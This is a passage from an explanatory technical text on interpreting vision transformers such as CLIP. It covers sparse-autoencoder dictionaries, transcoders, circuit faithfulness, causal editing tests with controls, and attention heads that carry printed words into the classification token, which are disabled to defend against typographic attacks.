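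### Variation across images and the reason for one prediction

TextSpan's phrases describe how a head's output varies over thousands of images. The main source of that variation may have nothing to do with a particular image, such as a photograph of a heron. Suppose a head adds 0.5 along the direction of "outdoors" for half of all images and −0.5 for the other half, a variance of 0.25. Along "reeds" it adds 2 for one image in a hundred and nothing for the rest, a variance of about 0.04. TextSpan would choose "outdoors" first and might not include "reeds" in its first five phrases, even though the head's contribution to a photograph with reeds is four times as large in magnitude along "reeds" as along "outdoors".

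Some components in CLIP matter only for rare images. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Variance also doesn't depend on which classes are being compared, so the direction along which a head's output varies most may add equally to the scores for heron and flamingo and have no influence on the choice between them.

To explain a single prediction, it makes more sense to start with the image itself. One can take the dot product of each head's contribution to the final token for that image with the difference between the vectors of the predicted class and its closest rival, then describe only the heads with the largest results. Disabling those heads and rerunning the model shows whether the answer changes once later layers have processed the altered tokens.

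## Learning a dictionary of concepts from the token

TextSpan and CLIP's word lists can only return phrases that someone put in the pool. Another approach is to train a second network to rebuild many tokens out of a few reusable parts, and to name the parts afterwards. People or a vocabulary must still supply the names, but the parts themselves are learned from the tokens.

### Why single neurons are poor units

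The most obvious units are neurons, the individual numbers in a token or in an MLP's hidden layer. To label a neuron, researchers collect the images that activate it most and look for a word that fits those images better than others. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled neurons in vision transformers layer by layer and found mostly colours and textures in early layers and more specific concepts, such as objects and animals, in later ones.

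But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a token of two numbers represents three concepts, with "bird" along (0.8, 0.6), "water" along (0.6, −0.8) and "reeds" along (−1, 0). The first number rises with birds and water and falls with reeds, so no single label fits it, even though each of the three directions has a clear meaning.

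*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with learned directions in a blind test. Raters saw 640 visualisations per layer, some of neurons and some of learned directions, and judged whether each was interpretable. Both the researchers and a separate group of 16 non-experts found the learned directions more interpretable at every layer.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its entries

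The learned directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that is much wider than the token. In a common version, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is a token at one layer and $b$ is a learned centre, usually close to the average token. The encoder computes a value for every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of entry $i$, so the decoder's reconstruction $\hat x$ is the centre plus a few weighted directions. Training minimises $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ over many images.

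An older version replaces TopK with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty on the size of the remaining values:

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so some tokens use more entries than others.

Suppose the three invented directions form the dictionary, with $b = 0$, $k = 2$ and an encoder that takes the dot product of the token with each direction. For the token (2.2, 0.4), "bird" gets 2.0, "water" gets 1.0 and "reeds" gets −2.2. TopK keeps the two largest values, and the decoder recovers the token exactly, since 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.2, 0.4).

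The entries start without names. To name one, a person looks at the images that activate it most and describes what they share. The residual replacement study found that this is easier when the display also shows the most active patch and class. The study labelled 200 entries per layer in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in all. In the supervised ViT, the entries progressed from colours and lines to objects, much as neuron labels do. One entry in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but not ones split across patches. An entry several layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Entries in the middle layers were the hardest to describe, because some represent things like the gap between two objects.

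### A wrong name and an unused entry

An explanation built from dictionary entries can fail because an entry has the wrong name or because the model doesn't use it. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an entry that would be easy to misname "gull". In its dictionary for bird photographs, the entry was active for 97% of western gull images and 90% of California gull images, but also for 77% of mallard images, compared with 70% for ring-billed gulls. The paper describes the top images as sharing a grey upper part and a white underpart, which may be more accurate but still needs checking against the mallards. Naming errors are easier to catch by looking at images that activate the entry only moderately, and at images that show the named concept but don't activate the entry.

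The second error can occur even if the name is perfect. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the token and doesn't involve the classifier head, so an entry for photographs taken at dusk might explain a lot of variation while adding the same amount to every class. After the last layer, the split is easy to calculate. Leaving the biases aside and including the scale of the final normalisation in $w_c$,

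$$w_c \cdot x = w_c \cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(w_c \cdot d_i) + w_c \cdot (x - \hat x)$$

For the invented token, suppose the heron row minus the owl row is (0.5, −1). "Bird" then contributes 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 to heron's lead and "water" contributes 1.1, so "water" determines the answer. This calculation isn't available at earlier layers, where only an intervention can show whether the model uses the entry.

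These errors need separate checks. Removing the gull entry might lower the score for "gull" no matter what the entry is called, so a successful intervention doesn't confirm that the name is right.

### How many entries can move CLIP's output

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of up to 49,152 entries on the layers of CLIP ViT-B/32. With the penalty version, patch tokens used 300 to 700 entries each, with more for patches near the centre of the image. Tokens in GPT-2 averaged 20 to 50. The CLS token used few entries in early layers and many more from around layer 6 or 7 onward.

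One would expect this pattern from a token that starts out the same for every image and varies little until attention adds information about the image. But the counts also depend on the penalty. In dictionaries for the MLP output at layer 5, the CLS token used 31 entries on average with a penalty of $10^{-4}$ and 1,285 with $10^{-5}$. The number of active entries is therefore not the number of concepts in the token. Comparing CLS and patch tokens within one dictionary is safer than comparing CLIP with GPT-2, whose dictionaries came from a different project. A dictionary trained on all tokens may also fit the CLS token poorly, since only one in 50 of this model's tokens is a CLS token.

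To find out which entries can affect the output, Joseph and colleagues set one entry at a time to a high value across all patches and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. Their steerability score squares the change in each word's probability and adds the squares. If an entry moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words, it scores about

$$n \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

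Their threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to about ten words. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled entries (11%) met this threshold, and about 100 of these had all their probability on a single word. In the deeper layers, typically 10–15% of entries met it.

CLIP may use more than a tenth of its entries, because the test can miss some effects. One entry promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without consistently favoring one word, so the score understates its fairly clear effect. Other entries had little or no effect alone, but Joseph and colleagues note that they might work only in combination. The test can also overstate an entry's effect, because it sets the entry to 150 everywhere in the image, which may be far above any value that a photograph produces. It therefore shows what an entry could do, but not what it did for a given prediction.

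They also report that steering entries reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for neurons. Both figures come from steering a quarter of the units in the last layer, about 12,000 entries but only 192 neurons. Neurons therefore reached more words per unit on average, and the dictionary's advantage comes from having more units.

### Suppressing an unwanted cue

Joseph and colleagues then tested whether removing entries could stop CLIP from relying on spurious cues. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, CLIP had to predict the gender label, and the cue was blond hair. On Waterbirds, the cue was the background. They selected entries whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold $\tau$ when the cue was present, and set them to zero in one layer.

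They chose the threshold on validation images using two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under the relaxed rule, they allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4% if the worst group improved. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy across layers and dictionaries.

| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
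| Selected entries, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Selected entries, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Random entries, relaxed rule | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Selected neurons, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |

Picking the best result from many layers and dictionaries makes the gains look larger than they would be on new images. The random entries benefited from the same selection and still barely helped, so the selected entries probably do carry the cues. The strict result on CelebA is small, however. The published percentages fit a worst group of 180 images, in which case 3.3 points would be six images. The neuron comparison on Waterbirds is hard to interpret because accuracy was identical at all 12 layers, which suggests that the selection often removed no neurons.

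The best layers were 2 and 5 on Waterbirds and 7 to 9 on CelebA. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to isolate before they mix with other features. Even with the relaxed rule, CLIP misclassified most of the worst group in Waterbirds. Information about the background may have survived in other entries or in the part of the tokens that the dictionary did not rebuild.

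The same approach, applied in the last layer, also worked against typographic attacks. Zeroing 495 entries, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

### Editing the CLS token at one layer or several

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained their dictionaries on CLS tokens and edited only those tokens. To edit a token, they multiply all the active entries by the same factor $\gamma$, decode the result and subtract the ordinary reconstruction to get a difference $v$. They add $\lambda v$ to the token, then restore its original length.

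A short derivation shows what this does. The centre cancels in the subtraction, so $v = (\gamma - 1)W_{\text{dec}}z$. The decoder's formula gives $W_{\text{dec}}z = \hat x - b$, and with $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$,

$$x + \lambda v = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat x - x)$$

The middle term moves the token further from the centre without using any individual dictionary entries. The entries affect the result only through the last term, the reconstruction error, so better accuracy after this edit is poor evidence that they correspond to concepts. Scaling $x - b$ without a dictionary would be a useful control.

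For CLIP ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, the edit helped at the last layer but not when earlier layers were included:

| Layers edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
| 12 | 68.1% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.7% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.4% |

Chatzoudis and colleagues think that the edits probably compound and make the later representations harder to match with the classifier. That is plausible, and it could happen in at least two ways. One is overshooting. Their best settings for CIFAR-100, which they found on ViT-B/32, give $\alpha \approx 1.05$, so a single edit roughly doubles the token's distance from the centre before the rescaling. Three such edits may move the token too far, and a single edit also worked less well when $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ was too large.

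Alternatively, the edit may disrupt the layers that follow. A changed CLS token produces a different query, so it may collect information from different patches. The next dictionary also receives a token unlike those it was trained on. Neither problem can arise after layer 12, because only the final normalisation and projection remain.

The experiment can't separate the explanations, because adding earlier layers also adds more edits. Editing layer 10 alone, at a strength chosen for that layer, would show whether depth itself is the problem. Joseph and colleagues got their best CelebA results in the middle layers, but they removed selected entries from all tokens instead of amplifying everything in one token.

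Choosing which entries to amplify could matter more than choosing the layer. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar training images to decide which entries to strengthen and which to weaken, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 85.4%. They conclude that useful entries exist but are hard to select, because training favours entries that help to rebuild the token over those that help to classify it. However, steering with the same labelled neighbours but no dictionary reached 84.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels.

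### Transcoders imitate a computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a token at one point in the network but not how the model produced it. A transcoder has a similar sparse hidden layer, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its dictionary entries therefore stand for steps in a computation. If the prediction is good enough, the transcoder can replace the MLP.

In the cross-layer version, entries can write to later layers as well as their own. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied it to CLIP. If $x_i$ is the input of the MLP in layer $i$ and $\phi$ is a sparsity rule such as TopK, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $j$ is

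$$\hat y_j = g_{1j} + g_{2j} + \dots + g_{jj}, \qquad g_{ij} = \phi(x_i E_i)\,W_{ij}$$

Here $E_i$ is the encoder of layer $i$, and $g_{ij}$ is what its entries write to layer $j$ through the decoder $W_{ij}$.

Each source layer's share of the output is its projection onto the total, and the shares add up to one:

$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij} \cdot \hat y_j}{\|\hat y_j\|^2}$$

Suppose three layers contribute (3, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, 0). The total is (4, 2), with squared length 20, and the layers' shares are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. A negative share means the layer's contribution points partly against the total.

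For patch tokens in ViT-B/16, each layer explained most of its own MLP output. For the CLS token, the shares were spread over many layers, and several early layers explained at least as much of the last layer's output as the last layer itself did. The researchers conclude that the CLS token gathers its signal from layers throughout the network.

This conclusion applies to only part of the token, because the transcoder models MLPs and leaves out attention. Gandelsman and colleagues found that late attention heads supply nearly all the image-specific content that reaches CLIP's final CLS token directly. The shares also describe where the transcoder reads information, which may not be where the model computes it. If a feature from layer 2 persists in the residual stream, the transcoder can detect it there and write straight to layer 12, even if the model's layer 12 MLP transforms it.

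How well the transcoder replaces the MLPs also depends on the token. The figures below are for ViT-B/32 with every MLP replaced.

| Dataset | Intact model | Replaced for CLS only | Replaced for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The result for CLS is encouraging, but it may have been easy to get because the MLPs' direct contributions have little effect on CLIP's accuracy. Ordinary transcoders, which stay within one layer, did about as well, so the reason to use the cross-layer version is its breakdown by layer.

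Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested the shares by editing the last MLP's predicted output for each image. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the source layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.5% or slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, when they ranked the layers using all tokens, accuracy was nearly the same without the top layer (59.7%) as with only the top four (60.0%). Leaving out a randomly chosen layer would have been a useful comparison, since removing any large piece might lower accuracy by a similar amount.

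### From entries to circuits

Researchers can link entries from different layers into a circuit, a graph whose arrows estimate how much one entry affects another. The residual replacement model does this with a sparse autoencoder at every layer of the residual stream. The strength of the arrow from entry $u$ to a later entry $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

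where $m$ is the predicted class's logit minus the mean logit, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3, its median is 1 and the two derivatives are 2 and 0.5, the strength is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. This estimates what would happen to the logit, by way of $d$, if $u$ fell to its usual value.

The search starts in the last layer with the $k$ entries that matter most for the class. It then selects the $k$ entries in the previous layer with the strongest arrows to those entries, and repeats this step back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained entries for green in layers 0 to 5, a round shape at layer 6, round fruit at layer 8 and Granny Smiths specifically at layer 9.

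To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to median values and measured how much of the logit remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

They averaged the score over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
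| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Entries, selected by overall importance | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Entries, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The full method selects entries by their arrows and corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. In the supervised ViT, the correction alone raised the score from 74.2% to 94.1%. How researchers search for a circuit can therefore matter about as much as which units they use.

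A second test removed the circuit and measured how much of the logit was lost. The full method scored above 99%, but random circuits scored 78% to 90%, so this test is poor at telling good circuits from bad ones. A third test, which is more informative about the arrows, removed a circuit's entries from one layer. This reduced the activity of its later entries by 54–55%, compared with 31–36% for random circuits.

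A circuit can score highly even if the named entries don't account for everything. Each layer has a node for its reconstruction error, and a circuit can include these nodes. One circuit for detecting the left side of an object does. Because the method averages each entry over all tokens, a circuit can show that the model used "green", but not whether the information passed through the CLS token or the patches.

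The best evidence for individual names comes from removing entries. In the circuit for a freight car, one entry responded to graffiti, which is common on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers looked for spurious cues like this in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed the entries that responded to them. This improved how well the class score separates real examples from images that show only the cue, from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. These results support both the names and the claim that the model used these entries.

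### Are transcoder circuits more faithful?

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, build circuits from cross-layer transcoders instead. One advantage is that the connections between a transcoder's entries can be read from its weights. To measure the connection from entry $s$ to entry $t$, they add up the directions that $s$ writes to the layers between the two and take the dot product of this sum with the direction that $t$ reads. They then multiply the result by how often both entries are active together, because two entries can be strongly connected in the weights but almost never active at the same time.

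They call the result a global concept circuit and describe it as independent of the input. Strictly, the multiplication makes it depend on the dataset, so a connection that matters only for rare images gets a low weight. To test the circuits, they replaced a class's ten most important upstream entries with their averages and measured accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes.

| Entries replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
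|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Top ten by both | 22% | 62% | 44% |

Random entries are a weak baseline because many of them may be inactive for the class. The rows for weight alone and joint activity alone are better controls, and combining the two did more damage than either alone in all three models.

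For single predictions, Chen, Li and Peng estimate the arrows from gradients, sum them over token positions and keep the most influential. They claim that these transcoder circuits are more faithful than circuits made from sparse autoencoders. To test this, they replaced all entries outside the circuit with averages and computed the ratio used in the residual replacement study, then repeated the measurement with the circuit itself removed. They report that transcoder circuits did consistently better on both measures in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT, on 50 random ImageNet classes.

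The result supports transcoders, but the two methods have different tasks. Autoencoder entries in the residual stream represent everything a token contains, so replacing them with averages removes most of the model's information about the image. Transcoder entries represent only MLP outputs, so attention can still carry information from surrounding patches. The ratio adjusts for this by subtracting the empty circuit's score, but a score of 90% may still cover a smaller part of the model's computation for one method than for the other. The comparison also depends on how well each method finds its circuits, since correcting the gradients made a large difference for autoencoders.

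### What the dictionary misses and how it can change

A dictionary can rebuild most of a token and still lose the part that decides the prediction. In the invented example, if TopK may keep only one entry, it keeps "bird", and the rebuilt token is (1.6, 1.2). The error is (0.6, −0.8). Its squared length is 1 and the token's is 5, so the dictionary explains 80% of the token's squared length. But the missing part was the water, and losing it changes heron's lead over owl from 0.7 to −0.4.

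Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues measured this loss by replacing CLIP's final CLS token with its reconstruction.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32, original | ViT-B/32, rebuilt | ViT-B/16, original | ViT-B/16, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.6% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 54.8% |

The loss varies so much that a dictionary needs checking on the images it will explain. A dictionary trained on all three datasets left about 21% of the variance unexplained on CIFAR-100, but on CUB-200 its error was nearly twice the variance, which is worse than always returning the average token. For a single prediction, the term $w_c \cdot (x - \hat x)$ needs the same check as the part of an embedding that SpLiCE's words don't capture.

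Allowing more active entries reduces the error. When Chen, Li and Peng varied these settings for their transcoders, larger dictionaries with more active entries explained more variance, but the individual entries were less clearly about one thing. As a compromise, they chose 6,144 entries with a sparsity of 35.

The dictionary also depends on how it was trained. Many sets of directions can rebuild the same tokens about equally well, and the loss does not single out one of them, so two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different entries. Changing the dictionary's size has a similar effect. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues compared 13 combinations of size and sparsity that all gave between 64.1% and 64.6% accuracy on CLIP ViT-B/32. Cosine similarities between steering directions from different combinations ranged from 0.14 to above 0.9. If "reeds" has its own entry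 in one dictionary but is part of "marsh" in another, an explanation that cites "reeds" partly reflects the choice of dictionary. A simple check is to train a second dictionary from a different random start and see whether a matching entry appears and has the same effect on the logit.

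## Testing a decoded concept by changing it inside the model

To find out whether a prediction depends on a decoded concept, a researcher changes the concept inside the model, runs the remaining layers and records how the logit changes. Almost any change to a token moves the logit a little, so the result is informative only when compared with the effects of other changes.

### Stating the claim and choosing the edit

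The claim "the model uses reeds" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the concept, token, layer and class, for example that information about reeds in the CLS token after layer 8 raises the logit for "heron". It also specifies which images it covers, because the effect may exist only in photographs that show reeds. It is best to write the claim down before testing, because trying ten concepts at 12 layers gives 120 chances to find a large effect by luck.

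Suppose a probe finds a unit vector $v$ for which the dot product $h \cdot v$ with the token $h$ is higher when the image shows reeds. The table shows four possible edits to the token $h = (3, 1)$ with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which gives $h \cdot v = 3$ before any edit.

| Edit | Formula | Edited token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$ | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Replace by the average, $m = 2$ | $h' = h - (h \cdot v - m)\,v$ | (2.2, 0.4) |
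| Swap in the value from a matched image, $g \cdot v = 1$ | $h' = h - (h \cdot v - g \cdot v)\,v$ | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Add the direction with strength $t = 1$ | $h' = h + t\,v$ | (3.8, 1.6) |

Removal sets the value along $v$ to zero, but zero does not necessarily mean "no reeds". If the value is usually about 3 with reeds and 1 without, zero is unusually low even for an image without reeds. Replacing the value with its average, or with the value from a well-matched image such as the same photograph with the reeds painted out, avoids this problem. Researchers can also swap the whole token, but this also transfers every other difference between the two images.

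A swap is a useful test only if the claim predicts that it will change the model's answer. Swapping tokens between two photographs of herons among reeds should change nothing, so an unchanged answer there is no evidence. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify pairs of sentences from a CLS token. They ran swaps on all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked separately at those where their hypothesis predicted a new answer. Probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every position and layer examined, but the swaps showed that the model used it at only a few.

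Removing one direction may not remove the concept, because another probe may find it along a different direction. If the concept is gone, a new probe trained on the edited tokens should do no better than chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes properties from language models with INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. INLP can remove much more than the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average vectors for inputs with and without the property, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear probes from detecting the property.

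The conclusion depended on the method used to remove the property. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model's main task more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE.

### Measuring the effect against controls

The basic measurement is the change in the class logit, $\Delta s_c = s_c(h') - s_c(h)$. After the last layer, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed and included in $w_c$, removing $v$ changes the logit by

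$$\Delta s_c = -(h \cdot v)(w_c \cdot v)$$

At earlier layers, the researcher has to run the rest of the model. The change in the closest rival's logit needs measuring too.

The standard control is to edit random directions. *Amnesic Probing* removes as many random directions as INLP removed. If this does at least as much harm as INLP's edit, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

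However, removing the same number of directions doesn't guarantee edits of the same size. A 768-dimensional token of length 28 has a value of about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$ along a typical random direction. If its value along the reeds direction is 6, removing reeds changes the token about six times as much as removing a random direction does. A fairer control subtracts $6r$, where $r$ is a random direction of length one.

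A larger effect than random directions produce is still fairly weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Tokens tend to vary more along directions that a probe can read than along random ones, and later layers may respond to such directions in general. A second control therefore removes an unrelated concept that is equally decodable, such as whether the photograph is black and white. If this lowers the heron logit as much as removing reeds does, the effect is not specific to reeds.

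*Amnesic Probing* also restores the removed property by attaching explicit information about it to the edited vectors. If performance recovers, removing the property probably caused the drop in performance. In the 2025 comparison, performance recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP in all three cases.

### A concept that is decodable but has no demonstrated effect

Suppose a probe detects reeds in the CLS token after layer 8 with 95% accuracy on new images, half of which show reeds. Removing the reeds direction lowers the heron logit by 0.10 on average. Twenty random edits of the same size lower it by 0.12 on average, and 12 of them lower it by at least 0.10.

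If the reeds direction were no different from a random one, the chance of it ranking at least this high would be

$$\frac{12 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 62\%$$

The token therefore carries information about reeds, but the experiment gives no evidence that the heron logit depends on that information more than on an arbitrary direction. With 20 random edits, the reeds edit would have to lower the logit more than all of them for the probability of ranking that high by chance to fall below 5%, since 1/21 is 4.8%.

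The model may still use information about reeds that is in another direction or another token, or that reaches the CLS token after layer 8. The random edits measure general damage, so it would be wrong to subtract 0.12 from 0.10 and report a small negative effect. If only a linear head followed the edit, the random effects would roughly cancel. Their average loss of 0.12 suggests that edits of this size disrupt the later layers, so smaller ones are worth trying.

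### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a concept tests whether the concept is necessary for the prediction, while adding it or swapping it in from another image tests whether it is enough to produce the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction between amnesic probing and activation patching.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model adds 2 to the heron logit according to one of these rules:

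| Rule for adding 2 | Remove reeds from a photograph with reeds and water | Add reeds to a photograph with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Reeds or water | 0 | +2 |
| Reeds and water | −2 | 0 |

A removal test alone would make reeds seem irrelevant under the "or" rule, and an addition test alone would do the same under the "and" rule. The results also depend on the images. Under the "or" rule, removing reeds lowers the logit if the photograph has no water.

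### Why a controlled test can still mislead

Later layers are trained only on tokens that real images produce. If an edited token is unlike any of these, the model's answer may reflect the disruption more than the missing concept. Warning signs include a drop in accuracy on images without the concept and an effect that appears only when the edit is very large. It helps to test edits of several strengths and to check that the edited token is no further from real tokens than those tokens are from one another.

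Correlated concepts cause a different problem. Suppose the reeds direction $v$ and the water direction $u$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the heron row of the class matrix is $2u$, so the head responds only to water. If the token's value along $v$ is 3, removing reeds changes the logit by

$$-3 \times (2u \cdot v) = -3 \times 1.2 = -3.6$$

This large effect comes entirely from the water that the edit removed along with the reeds. Editing only the part of $v$ perpendicular to $u$, which is $v - 0.6u$, leaves the logit unchanged because $2u \cdot (v - 0.6u) = 0$. Finding the two directions requires images of reeds without water and of water without reeds. *Amnesic Probing* warns that INLP may also remove properties that correlate with the intended one.

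Other components can also compensate for a part that is removed, as later layers in CLIP did when Gandelsman and colleagues disabled neurons. A small effect may therefore mean that other components compensated for the change. Measuring the effect twice, once with later components fixed and once with them running freely, shows how much they compensate.

Removing a concept from the CLS token at one layer can also fail because attention in later layers adds it back from the patches. Suppose the token's value along the reeds direction is 1 after layer 8, and layers 9 to 12 add another 4 from patches that show reeds. Removing reeds after layer 8 leaves 4 of the final 5 units in place, so the logit changes little even if it depends heavily on reeds. Repeating the removal after every later layer would prevent this, but it would test a broader claim about all those layers. A more targeted option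 is to disable the attention heads that add the concept to the CLS token, as researchers have done for printed words in CLIP.

### Where printed words enter CLIP's classification token

Chen and colleagues weakened typographic attacks by deleting tokens that decoded as text, and Joseph and colleagues did so by suppressing dictionary entries. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the attention heads that carry the word written in the image into the CLS token.

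In one experiment, the name of a wrong class was printed at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Two linear probes were then trained on the CLS token at every layer of five CLIP models, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model.

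Measurements before and after each sublayer showed that attention consistently made both labels easier to decode, while MLPs tended to make them harder to decode. In the smallest model, attention also tended to increase the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the CLS token, and MLPs tended to reduce it. The pattern had exceptions in late layers. Hufe and colleagues suggest that MLPs compress or discard information. But the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode, so it is safer to say that MLPs obscure it.

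To find the responsible heads, the researchers added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured what share of the CLS token's attention to patches fell on the text:

$$T = \frac{\text{attention to text patches}}{\text{attention to all patches}}$$

A head that attended evenly across a grid of 14 rows would score 2/14, or 0.14. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. Accuracy for the word rose steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

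A probe's accuracy can also mislead. In that model, the highest-scoring head's attention to patches separated images with added words from the originals with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its apparent errors included originals with watermarks or copyright tags, which do contain text. A linear classifier trained on the same task scored 1.0 but labelled many originals with real text as text-free, because it had learned the peculiarities of the added words.

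### Disabling the heads for one token

High attention to text doesn't prove that a head makes the word influence the prediction. Hufe and colleagues tested for this influence by disabling heads one at a time in ranked order. They kept a head disabled if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had failed to help.

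Disabling a head here means setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero. Its contributions to the patch tokens stay the same, so any benefit must come from the change to the CLS token. The last column of the table gives accuracy at recognising printed words from a short list of candidates.

| CLIP model | Heads disabled | Attacked images | Ordinary images | Printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
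| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The loss of word recognition is a drawback for users but good evidence that the heads are labelled correctly. If the heads carry information about printed words, disabling them should make CLIP worse at reading while barely affecting how well it recognises objects. The larger models still recognise many words, so other components must also carry this information.

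The procedure chose heads because disabling them helped on attacked images, so improvement on other kinds of images is more persuasive than improvement on similar ones. On three sets of photographs with words on sticky notes, disabling the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, printed words had lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling heads chosen for that model raised it to 81.4%. The largest drop in accuracy on ordinary images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft.

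Detecting the text and blurring it before the image reaches CLIP is a simple alternative defence, and it gave higher accuracy than this method on the attacked ImageNet-100 images in all five models. But blurring has to be repeated for every image, and it does not show which parts of CLIP represent the word.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. In the selected heads, they set the CLS token's attention to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to $1 - \alpha$. For example, if a head gives 0.6 to the CLS token, 0.3 to a patch with the word and 0.1 to other patches, setting $\alpha = 0.9$ changes the weights to 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This two-way effect is harder to attribute to general damage, and the head's output remains an average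 of vectors that the model computed.

### Choosing the heads without class labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images to choose its heads. Two later papers from one team choose heads without labelled images. Both suppress the chosen heads by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which stops these heads from moving information from the patches into the CLS token.

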